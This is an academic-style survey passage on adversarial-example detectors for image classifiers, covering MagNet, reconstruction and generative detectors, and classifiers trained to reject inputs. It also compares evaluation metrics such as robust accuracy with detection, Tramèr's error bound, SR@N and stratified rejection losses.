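On MNIST, MagNet handled more than 99% of the inputs from nine of the ten attacks and 92.0% from the Carlini-Wagner $L_0$ attack. Some of these figures mean little because the attacks were weak. The FGSM tests allowed changes of only 0.005 and 0.010 of the pixel range, compared with the usual 0.3, and the undefended classifier still labelled 96.8% and 91.1% of the images correctly. The Carlini-Wagner attacks are a much better test because they reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%.

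MagNet did worse against the iterative attack with the smaller $L_2$ budget than against the one with the larger budget, because it relies on a reformer to repair small perturbations and on detectors to reject large ones. Meng varied $\kappa$, the Carlini-Wagner setting that trades a larger change for higher confidence. The reformer undid most perturbations at low confidence, and the detectors caught most of them at high confidence. In between, perturbations were too large to repair but too small to detect, so MagNet handled a smaller share of inputs. That share stayed above 80% on CIFAR-10 at every setting from 0 to 100, but an attacker who knows about the dip can aim for it.

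#### Choosing an autoencoder at random

Meng doesn't claim that MagNet withstands an attacker who knows its parameters, because the reformer and the classifier together form another classifier, and the attacker can run the usual methods on it. Meng proposes keeping a collection of autoencoders and picking one at random for each input or session, so that the defense relies on keeping the choice secret, much as a cipher relies on a secret key.

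This only works if the autoencoders differ enough that a perturbation made for one fails on the others. Meng trained eight together, with a loss that rewards accurate copies and penalises resemblance:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, ae_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(ae_i(x), \overline{ae}(x)\big).$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error, $\overline{ae}(x)$ is the average of the eight copies, and $\alpha$, set to 0.2, controls how strongly training pushes them apart.

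The Carlini-Wagner attack, as published, works on one network at a time, so Meng removed the detectors and attacked each reformer together with the classifier. Accuracy was essentially 0% when MagNet used the autoencoder that the attacker had targeted, above 90% when it used a different one, and between 80% and 82% when it chose one at random.

That last figure is close to the 81% expected if MagNet fails whenever it picks the autoencoder the attacker targeted. It picks a different one seven times out of eight and then labels about 93% of the images correctly (7/8 × 93% ≈ 81%). So the protection comes almost entirely from the attacker guessing wrong. Meng assumes that an attacker cannot feasibly fool all the autoencoders at once, but the experiment provides no evidence for this because it did not include a perturbation optimised against all eight.

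### Comparing the classifier's outputs

MagNet's other type of detector compares the classifier's output on an input $x$ with its output on the autoencoder's reconstruction, $ae(x)$. An adversarial perturbation may change the pixels very little and still have a huge effect on the classifier, because the attacker designed it to. If the autoencoder removes even part of the perturbation, the two outputs may differ sharply although $x$ and $ae(x)$ are nearly identical.

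Let $P$ be the list of class probabilities for $x$, $Q$ the list for $ae(x)$, and $M$ their average. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log\frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

which is 0 when the two lists agree and at most $\log 2$, about 0.69, when they have nothing in common. The detector needs no extra training beyond the autoencoder, and it reads only the classifier's final layer.

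When one logit is far ahead of the rest, however, the softmax function gives it a probability so close to 1 that even large changes in the logits barely affect it. Meng therefore divides all the logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before applying softmax. Suppose there are two classes and the winning logit leads by 30 on $x$ but only by 15 on $ae(x)$. Halving the lead is suspicious, but without a temperature both probabilities round to 1 and the divergence is about 0.0000001. With $T = 10$, the leads become 3 and 1.5, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.82, and the divergence is about 0.024.

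Raising the temperature further doesn't always help. At $T = 40$ the divergence in the same example drops to about 0.004, because both lists move towards an even split. But if the leads are 100 and 60, as they might be after a high-confidence attack, the divergence is about 0.013 at $T = 40$ and less than 0.001 at $T = 10$. Meng's experiments also found that low temperatures caught more low-confidence attacks and high temperatures more high-confidence ones, which is why the CIFAR-10 version of MagNet has one detector with $T = 10$ and another with $T = 40$.

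The comparison misses an adversarial image when the classifier gives the same wrong answer for the image and its reconstruction, for instance because the autoencoder copied the perturbation. It can also raise a false alarm when the classifier is unsure about a natural image, because slight blurring by the autoencoder may change the classifier's output.

Seldon's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, a guide to the company's open-source Alibi Detect library, extends this idea by changing the autoencoder's training objective. Training minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the classifier's outputs for $x$ and $ae(x)$, with the classifier's weights fixed, instead of making $ae(x)$ look like $x$. (This is the quantity that the Jensen-Shannon formula averages, with $Q$ in place of $M$.) Because the loss has no pixel term, the reconstruction can move to a quite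 different part of the input space, where a perturbation tailored to the surroundings of $x$ should no longer work.

At test time, the same KL divergence is the score. Unlike MagNet, this system uses the reconstruction only when the score is high. Otherwise the classifier labels the original image, so every image gets a label. In Seldon's example, two static attacks, one of them Carlini-Wagner, cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 93.15% on natural images to nearly 0%. Labelling the reconstructions brought accuracy back to well over 80%.

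Copying the input exactly would minimize this loss, as it would an ordinary autoencoder's. Seldon's version relies on a small internal code to prevent such copying, with 40 numbers for an image of 3,072 values.

### Reconstructing the predicted class

A detector can also condition the reconstruction on the classifier's label. Suppose an attacker has altered a handwritten 6 so that the classifier labels it 7. A general autoencoder may well reproduce the 6 accurately, in which case the detector misses the attack. A model that reconstructs the input as a 7 will produce a poor match. The detector then tests whether the image matches its label, which is closer to what the user wants to know than whether the image looks natural.

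Qin, Frosst and colleagues, in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, built such a detector from a capsule network. In this type of network, groups of units called capsules output vectors instead of single numbers. The final layer has one capsule for each class, and its vector represents both how strongly the class is present and what this particular instance looks like, such as its slant or thickness. To score an input, the system sets the vectors of all the other classes to zero and passes the predicted class's vector $v_{f(x)}$ to a small reconstruction network $g$. The score is the distance

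$$d(x) = \|g(v_{f(x)}) - x\|_2.$$

Qin and colleagues also applied the idea without capsules. They divided the second-to-last layer of an ordinary convolutional network into one group of units per class and reconstructed the image from the predicted class's group. For comparison, a third network reconstructed the image from the whole layer without using the label. All three networks had the same number of parameters, and they set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of natural validation images.

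On MNIST, none of the three models let through any adversarial input from FGSM, BIM or PGD. The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack fooled every classifier every time, and it went undetected on 63% of images when the reconstruction ignored the label, 28% when an ordinary network used the label, and 19% with capsules. When the attack aimed for a particular wrong label, the figures were 47%, 8% and 2%. Using the label clearly helps, and most of the gain doesn't require capsules. Qin and colleagues call these attacks white-box because the attacker could compute gradients through the classifier, but the attacks weren't designed to lower the reconstruction error.

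The results were worst on SVHN, a dataset of colour photographs of house numbers. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the $L_2$ distance, which measures visual similarity less well on larger colour images.

Even when a detector knows which class to draw, it may not be able to draw it. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a GAN whose generator $G(z|c)$ takes a class $c$ as well as a random vector $z$. Its second network, the discriminator, has two outputs. One is $D(x)$, the probability that $x$ is a real training image and not a generated one. The other is $p_D(c|x)$, the probability that $x$ belongs to class $c$. For an input that the classifier labels $\hat c$, this gives three scores:

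$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat c\,|\,x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \|x - G(z|\hat c)\|_2^2.$$

The last is Defense-GAN's reconstruction score with the search restricted to the predicted class. Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to an FPR of 20%, so a perfect detector scores 0.2 and guessing scores 0.02. The attacks were FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, and the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. The generator's score $S_g$ achieved 0.15 to 0.16 on MNIST but only 0.018 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing, because the generator could not reproduce even natural CIFAR-10 images.

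The discriminator did far better. A score that adds $\log S_R$ and $\log S_C$ achieved between 0.18 and 0.19 on CIFAR-10, and around 0.15 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 64 by 64 pixel images. It also needs only one pass through the network, whereas the search for $z$ took about 300 steps per image on MNIST. But $p_D(c|x)$ is the output of another classifier, so a large part of this detector checks whether a second classifier agrees with the first, and it will miss any input that fools both.

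### Generative classifiers

If a mismatch between image and label is what gives an attack away, the detector and the classifier might as well be the same model. An ordinary classifier is discriminative, meaning that it learns the probability of each label given the image and nothing about which images are likely. A generative classifier learns the joint probability $p(x, y)$ of image and label together, for example by fitting one density model to each class. It then picks the label that makes the pair most probable:

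$$F(x) = \arg\max_c\, \log p(x, y_c).$$

The values $\log p(x, y_c)$ act as logits, since applying softmax to them gives the probability of each label. Unlike an ordinary network's logits, they also have an absolute meaning. Suppose natural images of cats and dogs typically score about −100 for their correct label, and an attacker alters a cat image so that it scores −160 for "cat" and −158 for "dog". Softmax depends only on the difference of 2, so it gives "dog" a probability of 88%. But −158 is far below the typical score of a natural dog image, so the system can reject the input.

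Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built classifiers of this kind from variational autoencoders and gave them three ways to reject an input:

- Marginal detection rejects $x$ if $-\log p(x)$ is too high, whatever the label. This is the plain likelihood score.
- Logit detection rejects $x$ if $-\log p(x, F(x))$ is too high compared with training images of the predicted class, as in the dog example.
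- Divergence detection rejects $x$ if its list of label probabilities differs too much from the average list for the predicted class. It catches ambiguous inputs that lie between two classes.

The thresholds are a mean over the training data plus some multiple of the standard deviation.

#### Why a separate model can miss the attack

Li and colleagues use this design to criticise systems such as PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, which pair an ordinary classifier with a separately trained generative model. The two models may rely on very different features of an image, in which case an attacker can look for an input that lies on the manifold of natural data, so that the generative model assigns it high probability, but that the classifier gets wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele's on-manifold attacks showed that such inputs exist.

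A generative classifier seems to close this gap. It accepts $x$ only if $p(x, F(x))$ is high, that is, if $x$ lies close to natural images of the predicted class. The label should then be right unless the image is truly ambiguous, a case that divergence detection is meant to handle.

The argument is sound if the learned $p(x, y)$ is close to the true distribution, but that is a very strong assumption. A model with an accurate joint distribution would also classify images very well, and these models did not. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, two of the fully generative versions labelled fewer than 50% of natural images correctly, and a much deeper PixelCNN-type model reached 72.4%. Li and colleagues therefore ran their main test on natural images with only two classes, airplanes and frogs, where accuracy was above 90%. In response to the finding by Nalisnick and colleagues, they also suggested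 a second threshold to reject improbably high likelihoods, but they didn't test one.

With static attacks and a false positive rate of 5%, marginal and logit detection caught FGSM images on MNIST once the perturbation budget reached 0.3, which made the changes obvious to the eye. On photographs of airplanes and frogs, both failed at a budget of 0.1, which is about three times the usual one and also produces visible changes. The generative classifiers were still harder to fool than discriminative ones of similar design, but resisting an attack is different from detecting one. Li and colleagues suspect that detection was weaker on the photographs because of the model's pixel-by-pixel $L_2$ error, which poorly describes how natural images vary.

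To fix this, they fitted the generative classifier to the internal features of an ordinary network trained to classify CIFAR-10. This raised accuracy on all ten classes to about 90% and made logit detection work much better. But it gives up part of the original argument, because the density model now describes the features instead of the image. An attacker who can make the ordinary network produce typical frog features from a picture of an airplane will get both the label "frog" and a high likelihood.

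### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector for each class, using adversarial inputs as training material. The method later became known as GAT, for generative adversarial training. For class $k$, a network $h_k$ learns to accept natural images of that class and to reject images of every other class, even after an attacker has altered them to look acceptable. Its training objective is

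$$\min_{\theta_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \notin k}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(h_k(x+\delta), 0\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in k}\Big[L\big(h_k(x), 1\big)\Big],$$

where the first average runs over images of other classes and the second over images of class $k$. PGD carries out the inner maximisation.

Training alters only the images from other classes, because an adversarial input wrongly labelled "truck" must have started as a picture of something else. The truck detector therefore has to reject altered images of cats and ships, for example. Strictly, training needs only the alterations that make the classifier label the image "truck". Yin and colleagues drop that condition, which can only make the training attacks stronger and means that the detectors don't depend on any particular classifier.

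There are two ways to use the finished detectors. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier picks a label $k$, and the detector $h_k$ rejects the input if its logit $z_k(x)$ is below a threshold. The generative system has no separate classifier. It picks the class whose detector gives the highest logit and rejects the input if that logit is below a threshold.

The term "generative" needs some justification, since the detectors never output a density. Yin and colleagues treat the logit as an unnormalised log-probability,

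$$p(x, k) = \frac{\exp(z_k(x))}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ is impossible to compute but is the same for all classes and inputs, so it affects neither the choice of label nor the ranking of inputs. The training also resembles that of a GAN, with PGD in the role of the generator. As PGD gets better at turning other images into convincing trucks, the detector has to learn what trucks look like. The attacked images support this reading. Those that fooled the generative system had more visible features of the target class than those that fooled the adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues.

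Yin and colleagues attacked the detectors as well as the classifier. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the detectors for the first two classes had AUCs of about 0.92 and 0.95, which hardly changed when the attack was extended from 40 steps to 500. The integrated system could match an ordinary classifier's accuracy on natural images, but only by letting many more adversarial errors through. The generative system had about the same error rate under attack as the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, whose error rate was 53% at this budget. So on CIFAR-10 the main gain was a threshold that lets the user give up some accuracy on natural images for fewer errors under attack.

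GAT also takes a lot of computation to train, which Yin and colleagues call a major drawback. CIFAR-10 needs ten networks, each trained against a 40-step attack, and the full ImageNet would need a thousand. Yin and colleagues trained only one detector on ImageNet photographs, for dogs.

### Training a classifier to reject

In the tightest combination, the classifier learns to reject inputs as part of its own training, without any model of natural data. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) aim to reject any input the classifier gets wrong, whether or not it is adversarial. For an ordinary classifier, adversarial inputs and misclassified inputs are nearly the same. But a classifier trained on adversarial inputs labels more than half of the altered CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting every adversarial input would discard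 correct answers.

They start from a fact about probabilities. Call the highest probability in the classifier's output its confidence, and the probability of the correct label its true confidence. Suppose the confidence is above 1/2. If the predicted label is right, the two numbers are equal, so the true confidence is also above 1/2. If the predicted label is wrong, the true confidence is below 1/2, because the probabilities of all the other labels add up to less than 1/2. The two numbers together therefore separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly.

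Computing the true confidence of a new input requires its label, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate it. This network shares the classifier's internal features and outputs a number $A(x)$ between 0 and 1. Multiplying the confidence by $A(x)$ gives the rectified confidence. Ideally, $A(x)$ equals the true confidence divided by the confidence, which is 1 when the classifier is right and less than 1 when it is wrong. They train the network and the classifier together on adversarial inputs.

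An imperfect $A(x)$ can be good enough. Let $c$ be the confidence and suppose that $A(x)$ is within $\xi/2$ of its ideal value, for some $\xi$ below 1. For a right answer, the rectified confidence is at least $c(1 - \xi/2)$. For a wrong answer, the true confidence is at most $1 - c$, so the rectified confidence is at most $1 - c + c\xi/2$. The first bound is above 1/2, and the second below it, exactly when

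$$c > \frac{1}{2-\xi}.$$

If $\xi = 0.2$, the confidence has to exceed 0.56. For an input with a confidence of 0.8, the rectified confidence is at least 0.72 if the label is right and at most 0.28 if it is wrong. The system can thus keep only correct answers by first rejecting every input whose confidence is too low, then every remaining input whose rectified confidence is below 1/2.

The theorem holds only where $A(x)$ is accurate enough, and a deployed system can't check this because the error $\xi$ depends on the unknown label. An attacker can search for inputs where $A(x)$ is badly wrong. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only about half of the adversarial inputs in one of their tests met the conditions.

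The measured benefit was small. A preliminary test on adversarially trained classifiers compared confidence and true confidence as rejection scores, with each threshold set to reject at most 5% of correctly labelled inputs. Accuracy on the remaining PGD images was 57.2% with confidence and 88.8% with true confidence, so a perfect estimate of true confidence would be very valuable. In the main experiments, which used a stronger version of PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 57.3% with confidence alone and 58.2% with rectified confidence, the learned estimate. This gain was far smaller than the one from true confidence in the preliminary test.

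### What happens to a flagged input

When the detector flags an input, the system doesn't use the classifier's normal answer, but it still needs another way to respond. Wang and colleagues mention responding "don't know" or having a more robust method make the decision. In practice, that decision could come from a person, a slower model or an automatic correction.

Refusing to label flagged inputs is the simplest option, and it suits applications that have a fallback. A phone can ask for a passcode when it flags a face image, and a photo library can leave a flagged picture untagged. Refusal suits a self-driving car much less well, because the car has to respond to a road sign even without a label. If it brakes whenever an input is flagged, an attacker who can trigger flags at will could use them to stop cars. Filters for malware or banned images have to block or hold any file they refuse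 to label, because otherwise an attacker could get a file through by having it flagged.

Human review works when answers can wait and mistakes have serious consequences, as with medical scans or suspicious payments. A perturbation that fools a network usually doesn't fool a person, so a reviewer is a strong fallback. But reviewers have limited time, and in a busy service most of the inputs they receive may be false alarms.

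A slower model avoids the staffing problem and may be practical for applications that can spare a few seconds on a small share of inputs. It has to be more robust as well as larger, because adversarial inputs often transfer between models trained on the same data, and a larger network of the same kind may make the same mistake.

Automatic correction is the only one of these options that always gives an immediate answer, so it is the natural choice for a system that has to act at once. Seldon's system takes the new label from the reconstruction. Wang and colleagues use the class to which the GAN's discriminator assigns the highest probability, excluding the classifier's original label. For Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, this gave the correct label 83% to 84% of the time. Labelling Defense-GAN's reconstruction, also excluding the original label, was correct only 33% to 38% of the time,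 although it did slightly better than the discriminator on MNIST.

These accuracies cover only adversarial inputs that the detector had correctly flagged. The detector can also flag a natural image by mistake, and if the classifier had labelled that image correctly, excluding the original label makes the correction wrong. Keeping that label as a candidate lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points on the CIFAR-10 attacks with the discriminator, which seems a small loss wherever most inputs are natural. Even then, about one in six of the corrected labels was wrong, and a user who receives only the label can't tell which ones. An application that can't tolerate such errors is better off refusing the input or sending it to a human reviewer.

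## How to score inputs that the detector flags

A classifier with a detector can label an input correctly, label it incorrectly, or reject it. Whether a rejection counts as a success depends on whether someone tampered with the input and on what the user loses by getting no label. Papers count rejections differently, so the same system can score 72% under one convention and 12% under another.

### What AUC and detection rates leave out

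The detection rate, $1-\mathrm{FNR}$, is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags. It doesn't measure how many adversarial inputs the attacker can make. Suppose a detector flags 90% of them. If the attacker can fool the classifier on every test image, 10% of the images get past the detector with a wrong label. If the classifier is more robust and the attacker can fool it on only 30% of the images, 3% get past. The detection rate is also easy to inflate, because a detector that flags every input has a detection rate of 100%.

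AUC accounts for false alarms, but it also ignores the classifier. Yin and colleagues defend AUC on the grounds that error rates depend on the threshold, and they found AUC more stable and reliable. That is a fair reason to use AUC as they did, to check whether longer attacks weakened individual detectors. For their complete systems, they reported error rates at a range of thresholds.

When Tramèr (2022) compared published detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, some papers gave a single AUC, from which he could not derive a useful bound on the complete system's errors. He therefore used papers that reported either the system's errors or pairs of false-positive and false-negative rates.

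### Counting a rejection as a success

Meng counted MagNet as correct on an adversarial input if it either rejected the input or gave it the right label. Natural inputs had to get the right label, so rejecting one counted as an error.

This rule scores each input individually, so a paper can report separate scores for adversarial and natural inputs. A system that rejects everything scores 100% on adversarial inputs and 0% on natural ones, so a reader who sees only the first score will be misled.

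Tramèr's robust risk with detection closes this gap by scoring each test image together with all its altered versions. Let $f$ be the complete system and let $\bot$ stand for a rejection. The risk is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or }\ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. An image $x$ with true label $y$ counts as a failure if the system rejects or mislabels the unaltered image, or if at least one altered version within the budget is mislabeled and the detector does not flag it. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk.

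Without the condition $f(x)\neq y$ on the unaltered image, a system that rejects everything would have a risk of 0%, because it never gives a wrong label. The condition counts rejecting an unaltered image as a failure, so this system fails on every image and its risk is 100%.

The formula takes the maximum over every possible alteration, and nobody can check them all for a neural network. Researchers run attacks instead, so the robust accuracy they measure is an upper limit on the true value, and a stronger attack can lower the measured value.

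### One system, several scores

In a hypothetical test on 100 images with no attack, the system labels 92 correctly, wrongly flags 4 and mislabels 4. An attacker then alters each of the 92 correctly labelled images, trying first to get it mislabelled without being flagged and, if that fails, to get it flagged. The attacker gets 20 images mislabelled without being flagged and another 60 flagged. The other 12 keep their correct label whatever the attacker tries.

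| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy with detection | (60 + 12) / 100 | 72% |
| Robust accuracy with flags counted as errors | 12 / 100 | 12% |
| Accuracy on accepted attacked images | 12 / (12 + 20) | 37.5% |
| Flag rate under attack | 60 / 92 | 65% |

The 72% is the share of images that the system labels correctly without an attack and for which an attacker cannot cause a wrong label that goes undetected. It is the right measure when a wrong label is dangerous and refusing to label an image is harmless.

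The 12% is the classifier's ordinary robust accuracy, the share of images that are sure to get a correct label despite the attack. It matters when the application has no fallback.

The 37.5% measures how far a user can trust a label the system outputs during an attack. Most of those labels are wrong here, although the system scores 72% on the first measure. The 65% matters to whoever handles the flagged images, such as a team of reviewers, and it also shows how much service an attacker can deny.

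Applying Meng's rule only to the attacked images would give 72 out of 92, or 78%. This is higher than 72% because it leaves out the 8 images that the system failed on even without an attack.

### A bound from published error rates

Many papers don't report robust accuracy with detection, but Tramèr shows how to estimate it from three numbers that they often do report. A system can fail on an image in three ways. It can flag the unaltered image, which happens at the false-positive rate. It can mislabel the unaltered image, which happens no more often than the classifier's ordinary error rate. Or it can accept an altered version with a wrong label, which happens no more often than the false-negative rate under the worst attack. The chance that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their chances:

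$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \le \mathrm{FPR} + \mathrm{FNR} + R,$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error rate on natural inputs.

Tramèr applies this to a detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, with an $L_2$ budget of 4, it had an FPR of at most 20%, an FNR of at most 19% and an ordinary error rate of 5%. These add up to at most 44%, so their results imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%.

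The true robust accuracy could be higher, because the sum can count the same image more than once. For example, an unaltered image that the detector wrongly flags and the classifier would have mislabelled adds to both the FPR and the ordinary error rate. If the detector wrongly flags the unaltered version of every image that has either of the other two faults, the risk is 20%. So if all three rates are exact, the robust accuracy is between 56% and 80%.

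The worked example shows another source of slack in the bound. If the classifier alone would have mislabelled all 60 flagged attacked images, there are 80 adversarial images, the detector misses 20 of them, and the FNR is 25%. If the classifier would also have labelled the 4 wrongly flagged natural images correctly, the ordinary error rate is 4% and the bound is 4% + 25% + 4% = 33%. The true risk is 28%. The bound is higher because the 20 missed images are 25% of the adversarial images but only 20% of the test set.

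The bound is also only as reliable as the attack used to measure the FNR, and Tramèr treats figures from fixed attacks as approximations of the worst case. If a better attack doubled Raghuram's FNR to 38%, the guaranteed accuracy would drop from 56% to 37%.

### Attacks that failed and attacks that succeeded

The false-negative rate depends on which altered inputs a paper counts. Some attacks fail, which means that the classifier still labels the altered image correctly. Yin and colleagues found that this happened within the budgets they used, so they counted an altered image against the system only if the classifier mislabelled it and the detector accepted it. (They treat natural inputs as the "positive" class, so what they call a false positive is an adversarial input that gets through.)

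Including failed attacks can raise or lower a detection rate. Suppose an attack alters 100 images and fools the classifier on 40. A detector that flags uncertain predictions might flag 54 of the 60 failed attacks, because those images ended up close to another class, but only 12 of the 40 successful ones, because the classifier mislabels them confidently. Its detection rate over all the altered images is 66%, but it catches only 30% of the successful attacks, which are the ones that do harm. Another detector might flag 3 of the failed attacks and 36 of the successful ones, which gives it a rate of 39% over all the images and 90% over the successful attacks.

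Robust accuracy with detection avoids this distortion because an altered image that gets its correct label counts as a success even if the attack was weak. But a weak attack still makes the whole system look good, as in some of MagNet's FGSM tests, so a paper should also report the undefended classifier's accuracy under the same attack.

*Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) scores the attacker instead, using the attack success rate at N (SR@N). This is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the threshold gives the detector a false-positive rate of N%. An attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the attacker's target label and the detector accepts the input. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the attack produced the target label on 94% of the images and the detector flagged none of those,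 or that it produced the target label on all of them and the detector flagged 6%.

Bryniarski and colleagues report the attack's success rate at a 5% false-positive rate (SR@5), because many earlier papers used that rate, and at a 50% false-positive rate (SR@50). A detector that flags half of all natural inputs would be nearly useless in practice, so SR@50 measures whether the attack still works against an unrealistically strict threshold.

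SR@N makes attacks easy to compare on the same terms, but it doesn't count the system's mistakes on natural inputs. It also understates how often an attacker can succeed if any wrong label is acceptable, because Bryniarski and colleagues choose each target at random from the wrong labels. A high SR@5 is therefore good evidence that a detector has failed, but a low SR@5 is weaker evidence that it works.

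### Is rejecting an altered input always free?

Meng, Yin and Tramèr all count the rejection of an altered input as a success, however small the alteration. This is reasonable because the purpose of a detector is to reject inputs that someone has tampered with.

In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) object that rejecting an input often harms users whether or not the input was altered, for example when a self-driving car has to read a road sign. They argue that a system should label an input with a tiny alteration when it can, and should be penalized for rejecting it.

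Chen and colleagues use the example of confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT; Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020), which trains a classifier to give altered inputs low confidence and then rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold. On MNIST, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.4, they measured a robust accuracy with detection of 75.5%, and CCAT rejected only 1.82% of natural images. But they could make CCAT reject 99.3% of the test images by changing each pixel by at most 0.02 (about five grey levels out of 255).

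Tiny alterations also occur without an attacker, for example when there is slight dirt on a camera sensor (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2023, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*). When Addepalli, Jain and colleagues added random noise of one level (1/255) to CIFAR-10 images, CCAT rejected 78.6% of them, although an ordinarily trained classifier labelled 92.4% of the same noisy images correctly.

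The random-noise result is stronger evidence of a practical problem than the MNIST result, which concerns the worst alteration of a given size. A system could reject that alteration while accepting almost all random noise of the same size. Honest users are affected by the rejection rate under ordinary noise. The worst case matters when someone wants to disrupt the service by triggering rejections.

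### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Chen and colleagues introduce a rejection loss $\ell(r)$, a number between 0 and 1 that the system pays for rejecting an input altered by a distance $r$. A wrong label costs 1 and a correct label costs nothing. For each test image the attacker picks the alteration within the budget that costs the system most, and the average of these costs is the total robust loss:

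$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon}\ \max\big(\mathbb{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\},\ \mathbb{1}\{f(x')=\bot\}\,\ell(d(x,x'))\big)\Big].$$

In stratified rejection, the rejection loss $\ell$ never increases with the size of the change $r$, so the loss for rejecting a small change is at least as high as for rejecting a large one. Chen and colleagues use two versions of $\ell$. The step loss is 1 for changes up to a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget $\epsilon$ and 0 for larger changes. The ramp loss is $(1-r/\epsilon)^t$, which falls gradually from 1 to 0. With a budget of 8 levels and $t=2$, the ramp loss is 1 for rejecting an unaltered image, 0.56 for a change of 2 levels, and 0.06 for a change of 6 levels.

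Different applications need different losses, so Chen and colleagues recommend plotting a robustness curve from which a reader can compute any of them. For each $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the curve shows the share of test images for which the system accepts and correctly labels every alteration up to $\alpha\epsilon$, and either rejects or correctly labels every larger alteration up to $\epsilon$.

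At $\alpha=0$ this is robust accuracy with detection, and at $\alpha=1$ it is ordinary robust accuracy, with every flag counted as an error. For the system in the worked example, the curve starts at 72% and ends at 12%. Its shape in between depends on how large a change it takes to get the 60 images flagged. If a tenth of the budget is enough for 50 of them, the curve falls to 22% by $\alpha=0.1$. If all 60 need more than half the budget, it stays at 72% until $\alpha=0.5$.

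The total loss is one minus the curve's height at $\alpha_0$ for the step loss, and one minus the curve's average height for the ramp loss with $t=1$.

### Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary

Chen and colleagues also propose consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), a defence that should do well on this curve. CPR rejects an input if a slightly different input would get a different label, that is, if the input lies close to the classifier's decision boundary. It doesn't use a model of natural data.

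Suppose there are two classes, the budget is 8 levels, and every natural image lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least 6 levels from it. Without rejection, an attacker can push images that are less than 8 levels from the boundary across it. Now suppose the system rejects everything within 2 levels of the boundary. Even an image that starts 6 levels away can end up at most 2 levels on the wrong side, so the system rejects it instead of mislabeling it. If the attacker changes an image by less than 4 levels, it stays more than 2 levels from the boundary and the system still labels it correctly. The system therefore rejects only images altered by 4 levels or more, which is the behavior a stratified loss rewards.

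CPR runs a short PGD attack on each input and rejects the input if its label changes, because nobody can compute the exact distance to a neural network's boundary. On CIFAR-10, the attack takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4 pixel levels. PGD can miss a nearby change of label, so the argument above does not guarantee that the real system is safe. The attack also slows each prediction, since every step needs a forward and a backward pass.

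The tests on CIFAR-10 used a classifier trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. All the rejection thresholds were set to flag about 5% of the natural validation images that the classifier labelled correctly. Chen and colleagues attacked each complete system, with separate attacks to get inputs mislabelled and to get them rejected. The robust accuracy with detection was:

| TRADES classifier on CIFAR-10 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
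|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 48.7% | 15.2% |
| Rejection of low-confidence inputs | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| CPR | 57.1% | 21.9% |

Chen and colleagues report that CPR reduced total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3% in relative terms. At the larger budget, for instance, the loss fell from 0.849 to 0.787 under the ramp loss with $t=2$, or by about 6 percentage points. This is a real but modest improvement, and CPR rejected 9.6% of the natural test images to achieve it.

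The step losses add little on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 8/255, Chen and colleagues penalized rejecting changes of up to 5% or 10% of the budget, which is 0.4 or 0.8 of a pixel level. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so it cannot contain a change that small. The loss for CPR was 0.429 at both settings, the same as when they penalized rejection only for unaltered images.

The step loss clearly separates CPR from CCAT on MNIST, where the tolerated changes were large enough to matter. With a perturbation budget of 0.4 and no penalty for rejecting altered images, CCAT's loss was 0.245. It rose to 0.994 when rejecting images altered by up to 0.02 carried a penalty of 1. For the version of CPR built on standard adversarial training, the penalty raised the loss from 0.096 to 0.097.

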